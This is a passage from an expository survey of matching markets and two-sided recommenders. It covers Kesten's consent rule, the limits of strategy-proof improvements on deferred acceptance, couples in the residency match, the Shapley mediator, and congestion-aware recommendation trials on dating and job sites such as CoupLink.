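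The chain market has only one stable matching, so any stable rule must leave a and c where they are. Therefore, no rule can always be both stable and Pareto efficient for pupils, a result that Doğan and Yenmez credit to Roth. As with the mathematics and languages places in Turkey, the stable matching is wasteful only if the pupils' interests are all that count.

### Waiving a priority

The loss comes from b's application to X. In the first round, X holds that application and rejects a. Pupil a then takes Y from c, and c takes X from b. The application keeps a and c from getting their first choices, and b still ends up at Z.

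*School Choice with Consent* (Kesten, 2010) proposes asking pupils whether they would waive a priority that has no effect on their own assignment. If b agrees, the procedure removes X from b's list and starts again. Now a applies to X, b to Z and c to Y, and everyone has a place after one round. This is the modified version of deferred acceptance under which people were more honest in the laboratory.

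*Justifiable Priority Violations* (2026) notes that pupils never do worse by consenting. A pupil who refused would not gain much either. If b insisted on the place at X, a would go back to Y, c would claim X, and b would end up at Z again. In *Essentially Stable Matchings*, Troyan, Delacrétaz and Kloosterman (2020) call a matching essentially stable if every claim based on priority ends this way, with the claimant losing the place. They prove that Kesten's rule always produces such a matching.

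Since b gains nothing by consenting, the rule relies on goodwill. In a laboratory experiment, Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2024, *School Choice with Consent*) found that more than half of participants consented, and that making consent the default did not raise the share. They think those who refused probably distrusted the procedure. Every version they tried produced more efficient assignments than deferred acceptance. Assignments were most efficient when the waiver was compulsory, but participants were then less honest than when they could avoid it.

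Kesten's rule does not help the pupils who are worst off. *Unimprovable Students and Inequality in School Choice* (2024) shows that pupils gain nothing from it if deferred acceptance leaves them without a place or at the school they rank last. In a four-pupil example from *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), deferred acceptance gives the pupils their second, second, fourth and third choices, while Kesten's rule gives them their first, second, fourth and second. The worst-off pupil gets their fourth choice under both rules.

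### The cost in honesty

Neither Kesten's rule nor any other rule that improves on deferred acceptance can be strategy-proof. Suppose a's true order is X, Z, Y. If a is honest, deferred acceptance gives b and c their first choices, X and Y, and leaves a at Z. A rule that never makes anyone worse off than deferred acceptance has to do the same. But if a claims to prefer Y to Z, the lists are the same as in the original chain market, and a rule that carries out the swap there gives X to a and Z to b, so a gains by lying.

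Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, prove this in general. Suppose a rule gives some pupil a better school than deferred acceptance would, and consider what happens if that pupil lists only the better school:

1. Deferred acceptance leaves the pupil without a place. If it did not, the pupil could have got the better school from deferred acceptance by submitting the short list, which is impossible because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof.
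2. The other rule also leaves the pupil without a place. A rule that makes nobody worse off than deferred acceptance places exactly the same pupils, because placing an extra one would require an empty place that a pupil wanted, and a stable matching has none.
3. A pupil who truly wants only that school can therefore get it by submitting the longer list, so honesty is not safe.

Kesten had already shown that no strategy-proof rule can both improve on deferred acceptance and be fully efficient. The later theorem rules out any strategy-proof improvement, however small.

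Pupils may also need longer lists. Under deferred acceptance, a pupil who can get a school with some list can also get it by listing only that school. This is not always true under Kesten's rule. If a lists only X in the chain market, b gets X and a gets nothing. To get X, a has to list Y as well, because applying to Y starts the chain that frees the place. Pápai (2026), in *Singleton-Attainability and Transparent Access in Matching*, proves that every improvement on deferred acceptance sometimes has this drawback. Under Kesten's rule, the number of schools a pupil may have to list grows without limit as the market grows. A cap on the length of lists could therefore put a school out of reach even for a pupil who lists it.

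### How many pupils could gain in New York

Some of the loss comes from lotteries. Suppose X gives the three pupils equal priority, and a draw set its order c, b, a. Letting a and c swap would then override b's lottery number but no real priority. New York's high schools had many such ties, so Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues estimated separately how many pupils could gain from correcting the effects of the lottery and how many more could gain from overriding the schools' own rankings. They used the lists that about 78,700 eighth graders submitted for 2006–07 and averaged the results over 250 lotteries.

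| | Deferred acceptance | Best stable matching after correcting for ties | Efficient for pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils with their first choice | 32,105 | 32,702 | 34,708 |
| Pupils without a place | 5,613 | 5,613 | 5,613 |
| Pupils better off than in the previous column | – | 1,488 | 4,297 |
| Pupils in a blocking pair | 0 | 0 | 34,899 |

Correcting for ties would help 1.9% of pupils, and ignoring stability would help another 5.5%. However, the efficient matching would give about 44% of pupils grounds for complaint, roughly eight for each one who gained from ignoring stability. More than 90% of the blocking pairs involved a type of programme that ranks applicants itself, so those schools would also have had a reason to bypass the assignment. In Boston, by contrast, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that hardly anyone could gain.

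These figures assume that pupils would submit the same lists under the other rules. The theorem shows that some would have a reason to change their lists, so the real gains could be smaller.

The way the city drew its lottery made a bigger difference to how many pupils got their first choice than correcting for ties would have. Education officials wanted to give each pupil a separate random number at every programme. With one number for all programmes, 2,255 more pupils got their first choice, although 187 more got no place. A similar comparison using lists from an earlier year persuaded the city to use a single number.

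### Flanders and Amsterdam

Flanders, the northern region of Belgium, has adopted a form of Kesten's rule. A 2019 Flemish decree forbids assignments in which two pupils would both rather swap schools. Deferred acceptance breaks this condition in the chain market, since a and c each have the other's first choice. The decree also protects pupils' priorities, and Cerrone and colleagues say that it seemed to require both efficiency and stability. The education ministry began trying to introduce Kesten's rule that year. Pápai reports that a restricted version is now an option in secondary-school admissions, and that the studies behind its design had noted the problem with short lists.

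A court of appeal in Amsterdam rejected a similar improvement. The city used deferred acceptance with separate lotteries until 2016, and the court ruled that pupils could not swap their assigned places. One reason was that swapping could let a pupil with a worse lottery number get past one with a better number, as a would get past b at X. The court also argued that pupils would apply to popular schools they did not want in order to have something to trade.

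Kesten's rule answers the first objection because, unlike a private swap, it requires b's permission. The second objection still applies. When a falsely ranks Y above Z, the place at Y is useful to a only because a can exchange it for X.

### Couples with no stable matching

The residency match may have no stable matching, because couples can link their preference lists. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, have one post each. Doctors d and e are a couple who want d to work at North and e at South, and would otherwise move to another city. A third doctor, f, is single and prefers North to South. North prefers d to f, and South prefers f to e.

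- If the couple have both posts, f has no job, and South would rather have f than e.
- If f is at South, North is empty, and f would rather be there.
- If f is at North, South is empty. The couple can then take both posts, because North prefers d to f.

If nobody has a job, f and either hospital would pair up, so no arrangement is stable. The usual proof that deferred acceptance finds a stable arrangement relies on an employer's held proposal never getting worse, but here North can lose d because South dropped e.

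The residency match therefore repairs its matching step by step. If one partner loses a post and the other withdraws, the algorithm checks whether anyone would now prefer the vacated post, and continues until it finds no blocking pairs. With North and South, it would never stop. On real lists, Roth and Peranson's algorithm produced a result in all five years they tested. Couples also made up only about one in twenty of the people who certified a ranking in 2026. In a large market, someone will probably take a vacated post before the chain of changes gets back to the couple who started it.

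### Lotteries over matchings

Choosing a matching at random may not resolve these conflicts. In the cyclic market, a coin toss between the seekers' favourite matching and the employers' favourite gives everyone an even chance of their first or last choice. Both matchings are stable, but the coin toss is not, because seeker a and employer Y are each other's second choice. Before the toss, both would gain by replacing some of their chance of a last choice with a small chance of being matched to each other.

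*Stable and Fair Random Allocations in a Two-Sided Discrete-Concave Market* (Imamura and Kawase, 2026) studies lotteries that avoid this problem and also treat ties fairly. For example, if two firms want a worker who has no preference between them, each should have an even chance of getting that worker. The paper proves that such lotteries exist whenever participants' preferences over groups of partners meet a condition which broadly means that they treat partners as substitutes. The operator can carry out such a lottery by drawing one of several stable matchings.

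However, such lotteries cannot in general be strategy-proof. Imamura and Kawase credit this result to Kesten and Ünver (2015) and Bando and Takase (2025), and leave open how much people could gain by lying. Kawase and Sato's procedure avoids the conflict only because it breaks ties using an order fixed in advance, so tied workers do not get equal chances.

### Providers who choose what to offer

On many sites, providers change what they offer to suit the recommender. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, study providers who each choose one item and want as many displays as possible. The recommender shows each user one item or nothing, and should meet four axioms of fairness:

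1. It never shows a user an item that gives them no satisfaction.
2. If two items satisfy a user equally, it shows them with equal probability.
3. The probabilities for one user do not depend on who else uses the site.
4. It shows the item that satisfies a user most with a higher probability than any less satisfying item.

They also want providers to be able to settle on what to offer. For any set of users and items, there should be a pure Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices where no provider can gain by changing only its own item. They prove that no recommender that always shows something can both meet the four axioms and guarantee such an equilibrium.

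The proof uses two providers, three items and three users. Suppose two publishers can each write about sport, politics or science, and three readers get the following satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Topic | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Politics | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Science | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

If one publisher chooses sport and the other politics, the first axiom means that reader 1 sees politics and reader 2 sees sport. Reader 3 likes both but prefers sport, so by the fourth axiom reader 3 sees sport with some probability q greater than one half. The sport publisher expects 1 + q displays, which is more than 1.5, and the politics publisher expects 2 − q, which is less than 1.5.

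The same pattern holds for the other pairs, and the third axiom makes q the same each time. Sport beats politics, politics beats science, and science beats sport, as in rock, paper, scissors. If both publishers choose the same topic, the second axiom implies that neither can expect more than 1.5 displays. So whatever they choose, at least one publisher expects 1.5 or fewer and can get more by switching to the topic that beats the other's, which means no pair of choices is stable.

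The recommender could stop this only by setting q to exactly one half, which breaks the fourth axiom. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz also show how to destroy any other market's equilibria by adding three such users. Leaving a fixed share of pages blank would not help, because the same argument applies to the remaining pages.

The theorem does not cover publishers who choose at random. If both chose each of the three topics with equal probability, neither could gain by changing its own probabilities, but neither would have settled on a topic.

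### The Shapley mediator

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz avoid the impossibility by leaving more pages blank when the available items are poor. Their recommender, the Shapley mediator, draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each visit. It then picks at random among the items that give the user at least that much satisfaction, or shows nothing if there are none. Each item's probability of being shown follows the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a group's earnings according to what each member adds.

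When the publishers have chosen sport and politics, reader 3 sees sport with probability 0.6, politics with probability 0.2, and nothing with probability 0.2. The number is below 0.4 with probability 0.4, and both articles then qualify, which adds 0.2 to each one's probability of appearing. It is between 0.4 and 0.8 with probability 0.4, and then only sport qualifies. Above 0.8, neither qualifies.

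| Shown | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Politics | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Each publisher expects one display. Switching to science would also bring one, and copying the other publisher would bring only 0.6, so neither gains by switching. But a third of the pages are blank. If a blank page is worth nothing, the readers' total satisfaction is 1.36. Showing each reader the better of the two articles would raise it to 2.0.

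Readers can also gain from this method, because it changes what providers offer. In another example from Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, the first provider chooses between a niche item and a broad one, while the second has only one item:

| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First provider, niche | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| First provider, broad | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Second provider | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

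If the site always shows each user's favourite, the niche item would be shown to users 2 and 3, and the broad one only to user 3. The provider therefore offers the niche item, although user 3 hardly likes it, and total satisfaction is 2.0. Under the Shapley mediator, the niche item would be displayed 0.7 times on average and the broad one 1.6 times, so the provider offers the broad item. Total satisfaction is then 2.145, despite the blank pages.

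The Shapley mediator is the only recommender that meets the four axioms, guarantees an equilibrium, and shows an item with a probability equal to the user's satisfaction with the best item on offer. If a blank page is worth nothing to users, there is no limit to how much worse off strategic providers can leave them under this mediator, or under a site that always shows each user's favourite item. If users prefer a blank page to any item, as they might when the items are advertisements, the mediator gives them at least a quarter of the best possible total.

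Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz call a recommender stable if it guarantees an equilibrium among providers. This is separate from stability in Gale and Shapley's sense, which requires that there be no blocking pairs. When the Shapley mediator leaves reader 1's page blank, the reader and the publisher of the politics article are a blocking pair, because both would rather the site showed the article. If the site always showed readers their favourite article, there would be no blocking pairs, but the publishers would have no equilibrium.

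### What deployed systems gave up

| System | Rule | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| New York high schools | Deferred acceptance with one lottery number per pupil | Better places for about 1,500 pupils in 2006–07 without breaking any real priority, and for about 4,300 more by ignoring stability |
| Boston schools, after the 2005 vote | Deferred acceptance | Almost no better places |
| Amsterdam schools, until 2016 | Deferred acceptance with separate lotteries and no swaps | Exchanges that both pupils wanted |
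| Flemish secondary schools | Restricted version of Kesten's rule, as an option | A guarantee that honesty is safe and that a short list is enough |
| US residency match | Deferred acceptance with repairs for couples | A guarantee that a stable matching exists |

New York also weakened the guarantee of honesty by limiting lists to twelve programmes. Between 72% and 80% of applicants listed fewer than twelve, so the limit did not affect most of them. The others may have had to leave out a programme they wanted.

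### Which results apply to a recommender

The conflict between stability and efficiency does not depend on how the operator learns people's preferences, because it concerns the matchings themselves. It arises only when places are limited, so it does not affect song recommendations. A job recommender has less freedom than a school district to choose the efficient matching, because b can still apply to X, and X will hire b instead of a.

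The theorem that no strategy-proof rule improves on deferred acceptance is less of an obstacle. A school district that adopts such an improvement gives up the guarantee that people can safely report their true preferences. A site that learns from clicks usually has no such guarantee, so it gives up less by trying to improve on deferred acceptance. The same applies to the result on lotteries. People could still game the improved rule, but on a large site, a would have to know a lot about b and c to see that applying to Y would help.

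The problem with couples arises wherever the value of one match depends on another. If a couple, d and e, use a job site, d may turn down a good post at North because e has found nothing nearby. A site that predicts each person's preferences separately will miss this. There may also be no stable matching for the site to aim for, though it is not required to produce one.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's theorem directly concerns recommenders, and it fits sites where providers earn money each time someone sees their work and can easily change what they make. It assumes that each user sees one item, though most sites show several, and that every extra display is worth as much to a provider as the first. The second assumption may be roughly true for a publisher paid by advertisers, but an employer with one vacancy needs only one suitable applicant.

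## Congestion and matching algorithms in working recommenders

An employer with one vacancy cannot use a hundred applicants. A site can cause this kind of congestion even when all its predictions are correct, by sending a provider more people than the provider can handle.

Suppose a job site has ten seekers and two employers, P and Q, with one post each. Any seeker who sees P has a 60% chance of applying and being suitable, and any seeker who sees Q has a 50% chance. The site shows each seeker one employer. If it ranks each pair by its chance of success, all ten seekers see P. The ten predictions add up to six hires, but P can hire only one person, and Q's post stays empty. If the site shows each employer to five seekers instead, P finds someone suitable with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and Q with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. The expected number of hires rises from one to almost two.

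The figures of 60% and 50% are correct for a seeker who has no rivals, but they are no longer reliable predictions once the site acts on them for everyone at once.

For a shop or a music service, sorting items by their chance of appealing to the user is the best ranking under standard assumptions, and each user's best list depends only on that user's tastes. Su and colleagues show that this method fails when both sides have limited time, even with accurate estimates. In their model, employers read applications from the top and may stop before the end, so the value of an application depends on which other applicants the site has sent. Ranking by the product of the two sides' interest in each other doesn't solve the problem, because the product still describes one pair at a time.

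Congestion is different from unfairness, although a limit on exposure can reduce both. In the example of the two potters, splitting the twelve shoppers evenly for the sake of fairness lowered their total benefit from 84 to 78, because the established potter could have served all of them. Now suppose each potter can fill only six orders. If the site sends all twelve shoppers to the established potter, six of them get nothing and the total is 42. The even split still yields 78, so the same limit now raises the total by 36.

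Equal exposure does not prevent congestion. An employer with one vacancy might receive five hundred applications, the same number as an employer with three hundred vacancies.

### Predicting a date on CoupLink

CoupLink, a Japanese dating service, has had more than 1.5 million users. Its recommendation feature shows a fixed number of people each day, one at a time, and the user likes or skips each one. Two people who like each other can exchange messages. In *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) call a mutual like a date, even if the pair never meets. Men send most of the first likes, so the researchers treat men as the consumers and women as the providers.

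If the site recommends woman j to man i, four more things must happen before they have a date. He has to log in, like her, and wait for her to log in and return the like. The site predicts the probability of each step and multiplies them to get the dating rate,

δᵢⱼ = λᵢ αᵢⱼ λⱼ βᵢⱼ

where λ is a person's chance of logging in, α is the chance that he likes her, and β is the chance that she likes him back. If these are 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.25, in the order of the steps, the dating rate is 0.04.

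The predictions are fairly good, scoring between 0.80 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Women's replies were the hardest to predict. CoupLink's existing system showed each man roughly the women with whom he had the highest dating rates, with small adjustments to reduce crowding. A woman who logs in often and returns most likes has a high rate with almost every man, so she appeared on a great many men's lists.

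### Counting dates that can lead somewhere

Sekiya and colleagues count only one date per woman per day, chosen at random from those she has, because a woman with twenty dates in one day cannot get to know twenty men. They call this an effective date. They use it to discount crowded dates and do not claim that people choose partners this way.

Let μ be the number of dates that a woman can expect. Each possible date is unlikely and roughly independent of the others, so her chance of having none is about e^(−μ). She has one effective date whenever she has any date at all, so her expected number of effective dates is 1 − e^(−μ). Dividing this equally among her expected dates gives the value of each one:

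(1 − e^(−μ)) / μ.

| Expected dates for one woman | Value of each date | Expected effective dates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

Five expected dates for one woman produce only about one effective date. If five women expect one date each, they produce 3.2 between them.

The measure is close to a count of the women who have at least one date, so a method that reaches more women will do well on both, and the two results should not count as separate confirmations. The one-date limit is also strict, since many people would happily write to two or three.

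### A cap measured in dates

Matching theory offers one way to limit crowding. Each man already has a capacity, the number of profiles he will look at. The operator can give each woman a capacity too, such as appearing on at most 40 men's lists, and run deferred acceptance to decide who sees whom. A man "proposes" to a woman when the algorithm tries to put her on his list, and neither of them knows about it.

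But women notice likes and dates, not how many lists they are on, and the same number of lists can produce very different numbers of likes and dates. Sekiya and colleagues therefore measure a woman's capacity in expected dates. With a cap of 1.5 expected dates, a woman whose dating rate is 0.05 with every man can appear on 30 lists, while one whose rate is 0.005 can appear on 300. They call the method exposure-constrained deferred acceptance.

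Deferred acceptance normally takes many rounds of proposals and rejections, which would be slow on a large site. Here it takes a single pass through the pairs, because men and women rank each other by the same number, the pair's dating rate. The algorithm sorts all pairs from the highest rate to the lowest and recommends each pair if both people have room for another recommendation. A woman never needs to drop a proposal for a better one, as an employer would in ordinary deferred acceptance, because every later proposal is worse than the ones she already holds.

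For example, suppose two men can each see one woman, and each woman has a cap of 0.12 expected dates.

| Pair, in order | Dating rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Man 1, woman A | 0.10 | Recommend; A has 0.02 left |
| Man 2, woman A | 0.08 | Recommend with probability 0.02/0.08, or one quarter |
| Man 1, woman B | 0.05 | Skip; man 1's list is full |
| Man 2, woman B | 0.04 | Recommend with probability three quarters |

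The shortcut does not work if the site ranks each person's potential matches by how much that person likes them, because a woman might then get a better proposal later. Ranking by likes alone also produced far fewer dates in the simulations.

### What the simulations showed

Sekiya and colleagues first simulated markets of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 25 recommendations per man. Ordinary deferred acceptance, with each woman appearing on at most 25 lists, produced 0.303 dates per man, compared with 0.354 when each man saw his best prospects. Both methods produced 0.23 effective dates per man, because the loss of dates cancelled out the gain from less crowding. Raising the cap to 40 lists increased effective dates to 0.244.

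They then used CoupLink's predictions for about 8,000 men and 5,000 women in the Kanto region, which includes Tokyo, with 65 recommendations per man. For each method, the table gives the cap that produced the most effective dates.

| Method | Dates per man | Effective dates per man | Men with a date | Women with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of a like | 0.040 | 0.024 | 2.9% | 3.4% |
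| Highest dating rate | 0.123 | 0.058 | 5.1% | 8.6% |
| CoupLink's existing system | 0.118 | 0.058 | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Cap of 140 lists | 0.103 | 0.061 | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Cap of 22 expected likes | 0.105 | 0.060 | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| Cap of 1.5 expected dates | 0.093 | 0.062 | 4.0% | 9.3% |

Compared with the existing system, the cap on dates reduced total dates by about 21% and raised effective dates by about 7%. More women had a date, but fewer men did. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a crowded date is worth, since a man who cares about having any date at all would prefer the existing system.

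The best cap was ten times the average woman's 0.15 expected dates, so it affected only women with unusually high dating rates. Tighter caps removed promising pairs without relieving much crowding.

### The January 2026 rollout

CoupLink applied the cap of 1.5 expected dates in Kanto from January 13 to 26, 2026. The Kansai–Tokai region, which includes Osaka and Nagoya, kept the existing system. According to the trial's public registration, *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Komatsu, 2026), a computer-generated random number decided which region would get the new system. The registration lists 4,438 men and 11,685 women as affected in Kanto, and 2,342 men and 9,122 women in the comparison region.

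The researchers randomised regions instead of individual users because a recommendation to one man affects others. If half the men in Tokyo stopped seeing the most popular women, the other half would face less competition for them, so comparing the two halves would be misleading.

The table shows how outcomes changed in Kanto compared with Kansai–Tokai. The "predicted" column uses the site's forecasts when it made the recommendations. The other columns use what people did in the following two weeks. An asterisk marks estimates with a p-value below 0.05.

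| Outcome | Predicted | Observed, all users | Observed, without the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates per man | −0.003* | −0.002 | +0.003 |
| Effective dates per man | +0.001* | +0.002 | +0.003* |
| Share of men with a date | −0.001* | −0.001 | +0.002 |
| Share of women with a date | +0.004* | +0.003 | +0.005 |
| Likes per woman | +0.415* | +0.264* | +0.334* |
| Messages per man | – | −0.002 | 0.000 |
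| Messages per woman | – | −0.004 | 0.000 |

Across all users, the new system clearly increased the number of likes women received. It had no statistically significant effect on dates, effective dates or the share of people with a date. Messaging fell slightly, but the evidence for this is weak (p between 0.05 and 0.10 for messages per woman).

The gains are clearer in the last column, which leaves out the top 0.1% of receiver-days (a receiver-day is one woman's record for one day). Before the rollout, this group received 4.6% of all recommendations in Kanto. These women returned likes unusually often, but their dates led to an exchange of messages only about a third as often as other women's. Sekiya and colleagues conclude that the old system was sending men to women who were unlikely to talk to them. The results were similar when they left out the top 0.5% or 1%. They cite a precedent for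 this kind of exclusion in the evaluation of a redesigned ranking on VolunteerMatch, a site that connects volunteers with charities.

Excluding the most crowded women is a reasonable way to find out who gained, but it cannot show the net effect. The cap works by moving attention away from these women, so excluding them omits their losses while still counting the gains of those who received the attention. The exclusion also changes the sign of the estimate for dates per man. The public registration does not mention the exclusion. It lists a Gini index of inequality for each side, but the published estimates include neither.

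With only two regions, anything else that happened in Kanto during those two weeks would look like an effect of the cap. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their standard errors only suggestive. The Japan Science and Technology Agency funded the work with two companies, MiDATA and LINKBAL. MiDATA employs one of the researchers, and LINKBAL runs CoupLink.

The rollout therefore shows that an operator can run this method on a live site and spread attention without an obvious drop in the number of dates. It is much weaker evidence that users end up with better partners.

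### Putting a price on popular people

A Taiwanese dating site tested another remedy. Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2019), in *Prediction and Congestion in Two-Sided Markets*, describe a method that gives each possible partner an imaginary price. The algorithm estimates how much a man would like each woman, then raises the prices of women whom too many men want and lowers the others until demand equals supply. It ranks women for each man by his estimated benefit minus their price. If he values one woman at 10 and another at 7, and their prices are 5 and 1, the woman he values at 7 comes first on his list.

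Unlike a cap, a price affects every recommendation a little. It also varies by person, so the price of recommending a popular woman is lower for a man she would probably like than for one she would probably turn down. In simulations with data from about 490,000 users, the number of different people recommended by ordinary methods was less than 30% of the number of recommendations. Prices raised this to more than 60%.

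The researchers later tested the method in a large field experiment. *Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two-Sided Matching* (Chen, Hsieh and Lin, 2023) reports less inequality and substantially more matched couples than under competing algorithms. The site divided all its registered users into one group that received the new recommendations and two control groups, according to a National Taiwan University summary, *Reducing Recommendation Inequality on Online Dating* (NTU Highlights, 2023). The summary reports that the new method eliminated "superstar" users, those with very many recommendations, and that matches were "more than 1.2 times more" than in the control groups, which could mean a gain of about 20% or more than twice as many.

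This result is more encouraging than CoupLink's, but all three groups used the same site at the same time, so some of the difference between them could come from their effects on each other. The comparison of Japanese regions was designed to avoid this problem.

### Job recommendations on a national scale

Congestion matters more in the job market, where sending everyone to the same employers could leave posts unfilled and people out of work. Public employment services have run trials large enough to look for congestion.

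*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a French public website that directs job seekers to firms likely to hire, whether or not they have advertised a vacancy. In late 2019, the service emailed about 534,000 randomly chosen job seekers with links to particular firms, while about 267,000 others received no email. The researchers chose the links to maximise total expected employment in each local market. They assumed that each extra application to a firm adds less than the one before, and that people are less likely to get a job outside their own occupation.

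The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1%, with no significant effect on job finding overall. They made people 18% more likely to join a recommended firm, but from a very low base. People applied to about 7% of the firms recommended to them, and would have applied to most of those anyway. About one in 143 of the additional applications led to a job. That was 2.7 times the success rate for the average firm on the website, so the advice was good but few people followed it.

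The researchers measured congestion by randomly assigning firms to receive either few recommendations or about twice as many. Applications seemed less likely to succeed at firms that received more applications, but the estimate was imprecise because few people applied. The trial also compared emailed recommendations with no emails, so it cannot show how much allowing for congestion improved the recommendations.

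The Swedish employment service used a much simpler safeguard by leaving out of its recommendations any vacancy with more than 200 clicks in the past month, roughly the most popular 15%. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) built the recommender, described in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, to suggest vacancies clicked by people with similar histories. Between April 2021 and March 2022, they randomised 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies, so that half the users saw recommendations and half the vacancies could appear in them.

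Employment rose by about 0.7% among users who saw recommendations, or 0.6% according to *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, another abstract of the study. The researchers measured congestion directly among users who saw no recommendations. These users applied equally often to vacancies that the site recommended to others and to vacancies it withheld, but were 1.5% less likely to get a job at the recommended ones. This loss accounted for very little of the overall result. The gains were larger for less popular vacancies.

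Congestion can still matter in job recommendation. The Swedish system may have caused little of it because the most crowded vacancies had been removed in advance and applications to recommended vacancies rose by only 2%. Behaghel and colleagues also describe a trial by Altmann and colleagues in which job advice helped those who received it, but considerably displaced other people when most job seekers in a local market received it. The trials by Bied and colleagues do not settle how much congestion matters, because they compared designs and did not measure what would happen if everyone used the best one.

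### Protecting each user's own list

A cap or a price can give someone a worse list for other people's benefit. In the example with two men and two women, man 2 was twice as likely to get a date with woman A as with woman B, but he saw woman B three quarters of the time. In *MODE*, Tomita (2026) proposes a method that avoids such sacrifices as far as possible.

Tomita separates two effects of recommendations on a job seeker. The direct effect comes from the seeker's own list, and the indirect effect comes from everyone else's lists, which determine how many rivals apply to the same employers. Seekers can see their own list and may resent a bad one, but they can hardly see the indirect effect. A set of lists is mutually optimal in direct effects if no seeker could expect more matches from a different list while everyone else's stayed the same. This is the idea of a Nash equilibrium, with lists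 in place of players' choices.

Suppose seekers a and b would each apply to employer X whenever they saw it, and to Y with probability 0.8. Both employers prefer a but will interview anyone whose application they read. Seekers and employers always look at the first place on a list and look at the second place half the time.

Seeker a comes first with both employers, so a's best list puts X on top. Seeker b would always be behind a at X, so X would read b's application only half the time. At Y, b often has no rival, because a sees Y only half the time and does not always apply. The value to b of showing Y is

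0.8 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.64

compared with 0.5 for X. Seeker b's best list therefore puts Y first, although b likes X more. This reduces crowding at X, and b also gains from it.

The algorithm begins with arbitrary lists, works out how many rivals each seeker would face at each employer, and gives every seeker the best list given that competition. The new lists change the competition, so it repeats the calculation until the lists stop changing. Sometimes it cycles through the same lists without settling, and it then returns the lists with the most expected matches so far. In simulated markets, about 10% of seekers ended up with a list that was not the best possible for them, but the total loss was close to zero.

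Tomita also tested the method on preferences estimated from about 1,000 users of each gender on a dating site. It produced over 10% more matches than the other methods that were fast enough to run on the full data. On a sample of 200 users of each gender, two slower methods that maximise total matches did slightly better. In a simulated market with 100 employers and 150 job seekers, those methods took more than ten hours, while Tomita's took a few seconds.

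All these matches are calculated, because no users have received the lists in a live trial. Even with the guarantee, a seeker whom few employers want may have the best possible list and still expect almost no interviews. An operator also can't use the method to make one person slightly worse off in order to help many others greatly.

### What the designs borrow and what they leave out

All these designs take from matching theory the ideas that attention is limited and that both sides' preferences matter. CoupLink's method also uses a matching algorithm, the Taiwanese method uses prices that balance supply and demand, and Tomita's uses an equilibrium. The Swedish 200-click filter is the crudest capacity limit.

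None of these recommenders aims for a stable matching of people. With a cap on the number of lists, CoupLink's procedure produces a matching with no blocking pairs, but only according to the site's scores, which combine taste with the chance that someone logs in. A man and a woman who would prefer each other to everyone they see may have a low score because she rarely opens the app, and the site may never introduce them. Sekiya and colleagues argue that stability is not essential because the algorithm only decides who sees whom. Users still choose whom to like, and they can search for people the site has not recommended. Requiring stability could also leave more people without a partner when each has few opportunities.

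Strategy-proofness disappears for a different reason. Users submit no rankings, so the theorem that proposers can safely be honest does not apply. They can still influence their recommendations. A woman who returns every like raises her predicted dating rate with every man and appears on more lists, whether or not she means to write to anyone. The women in CoupLink's top 0.1% behaved much like this, though there is no evidence that they did it to gain attention. A cap on expected dates limits what anyone can gain this way, so it partly defends against manipulation as well as crowding. Predicting conversations instead of mutual likes would address the cause more directly.

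### Advice that feeds a clearinghouse

A recommender can also help people before they submit their rankings to a clearinghouse, which preserves the matching rule's guarantees. Families who apply only to popular schools may not realise that their child could end up without a place. A strategy-proof rule makes it safe for them to rank those schools honestly, but they may still not know that their list is too short.

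In a 2022 study, Felipe Arteaga and colleagues tested warnings about the risk of getting no school place in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut. They used randomised trials and compared applicants just above and below the risk level that triggered a warning. About 22% of applicants with risky lists responded by adding schools, which cut their risk by 58%. They also enrolled in schools that did more to raise test scores.

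Under deferred acceptance, adding a school at the bottom of a list cannot reduce a child's chance at the schools above it, because the child applies there only after those schools have rejected the application. Families can therefore follow advice to add a school without strategic calculation. A job seeker who follows similar advice has to spend time on another application and may have to answer one offer before hearing about a better one.

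However, warnings do not create places, so if every family adds the same nearby school, the extra applications mostly change which children get in. Warnings can reduce the number of children without a place only if they lead families to schools that would otherwise have had room, so the system that gives them has to track where it is sending everyone.

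## The operator's own interest and its power to set the rules

An operator that can steer families away from crowded schools could also steer them towards whoever pays it. Matching theory omits this possibility. In Gale and Shapley's model, nobody profits from running the procedure or can change its rules. Real operators have budgets to meet, and they decide who may take part, what participants may promise each other, and what happens to anyone who refuses the result.

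The residency match comes close to the ideal of a neutral operator. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which runs it, is a non-profit that publishes its algorithm and has no posts of its own to fill. Yet critics have argued for more than twenty years that the NRMP serves hospitals at the expense of the doctors they hire.

### How the Match got its rules

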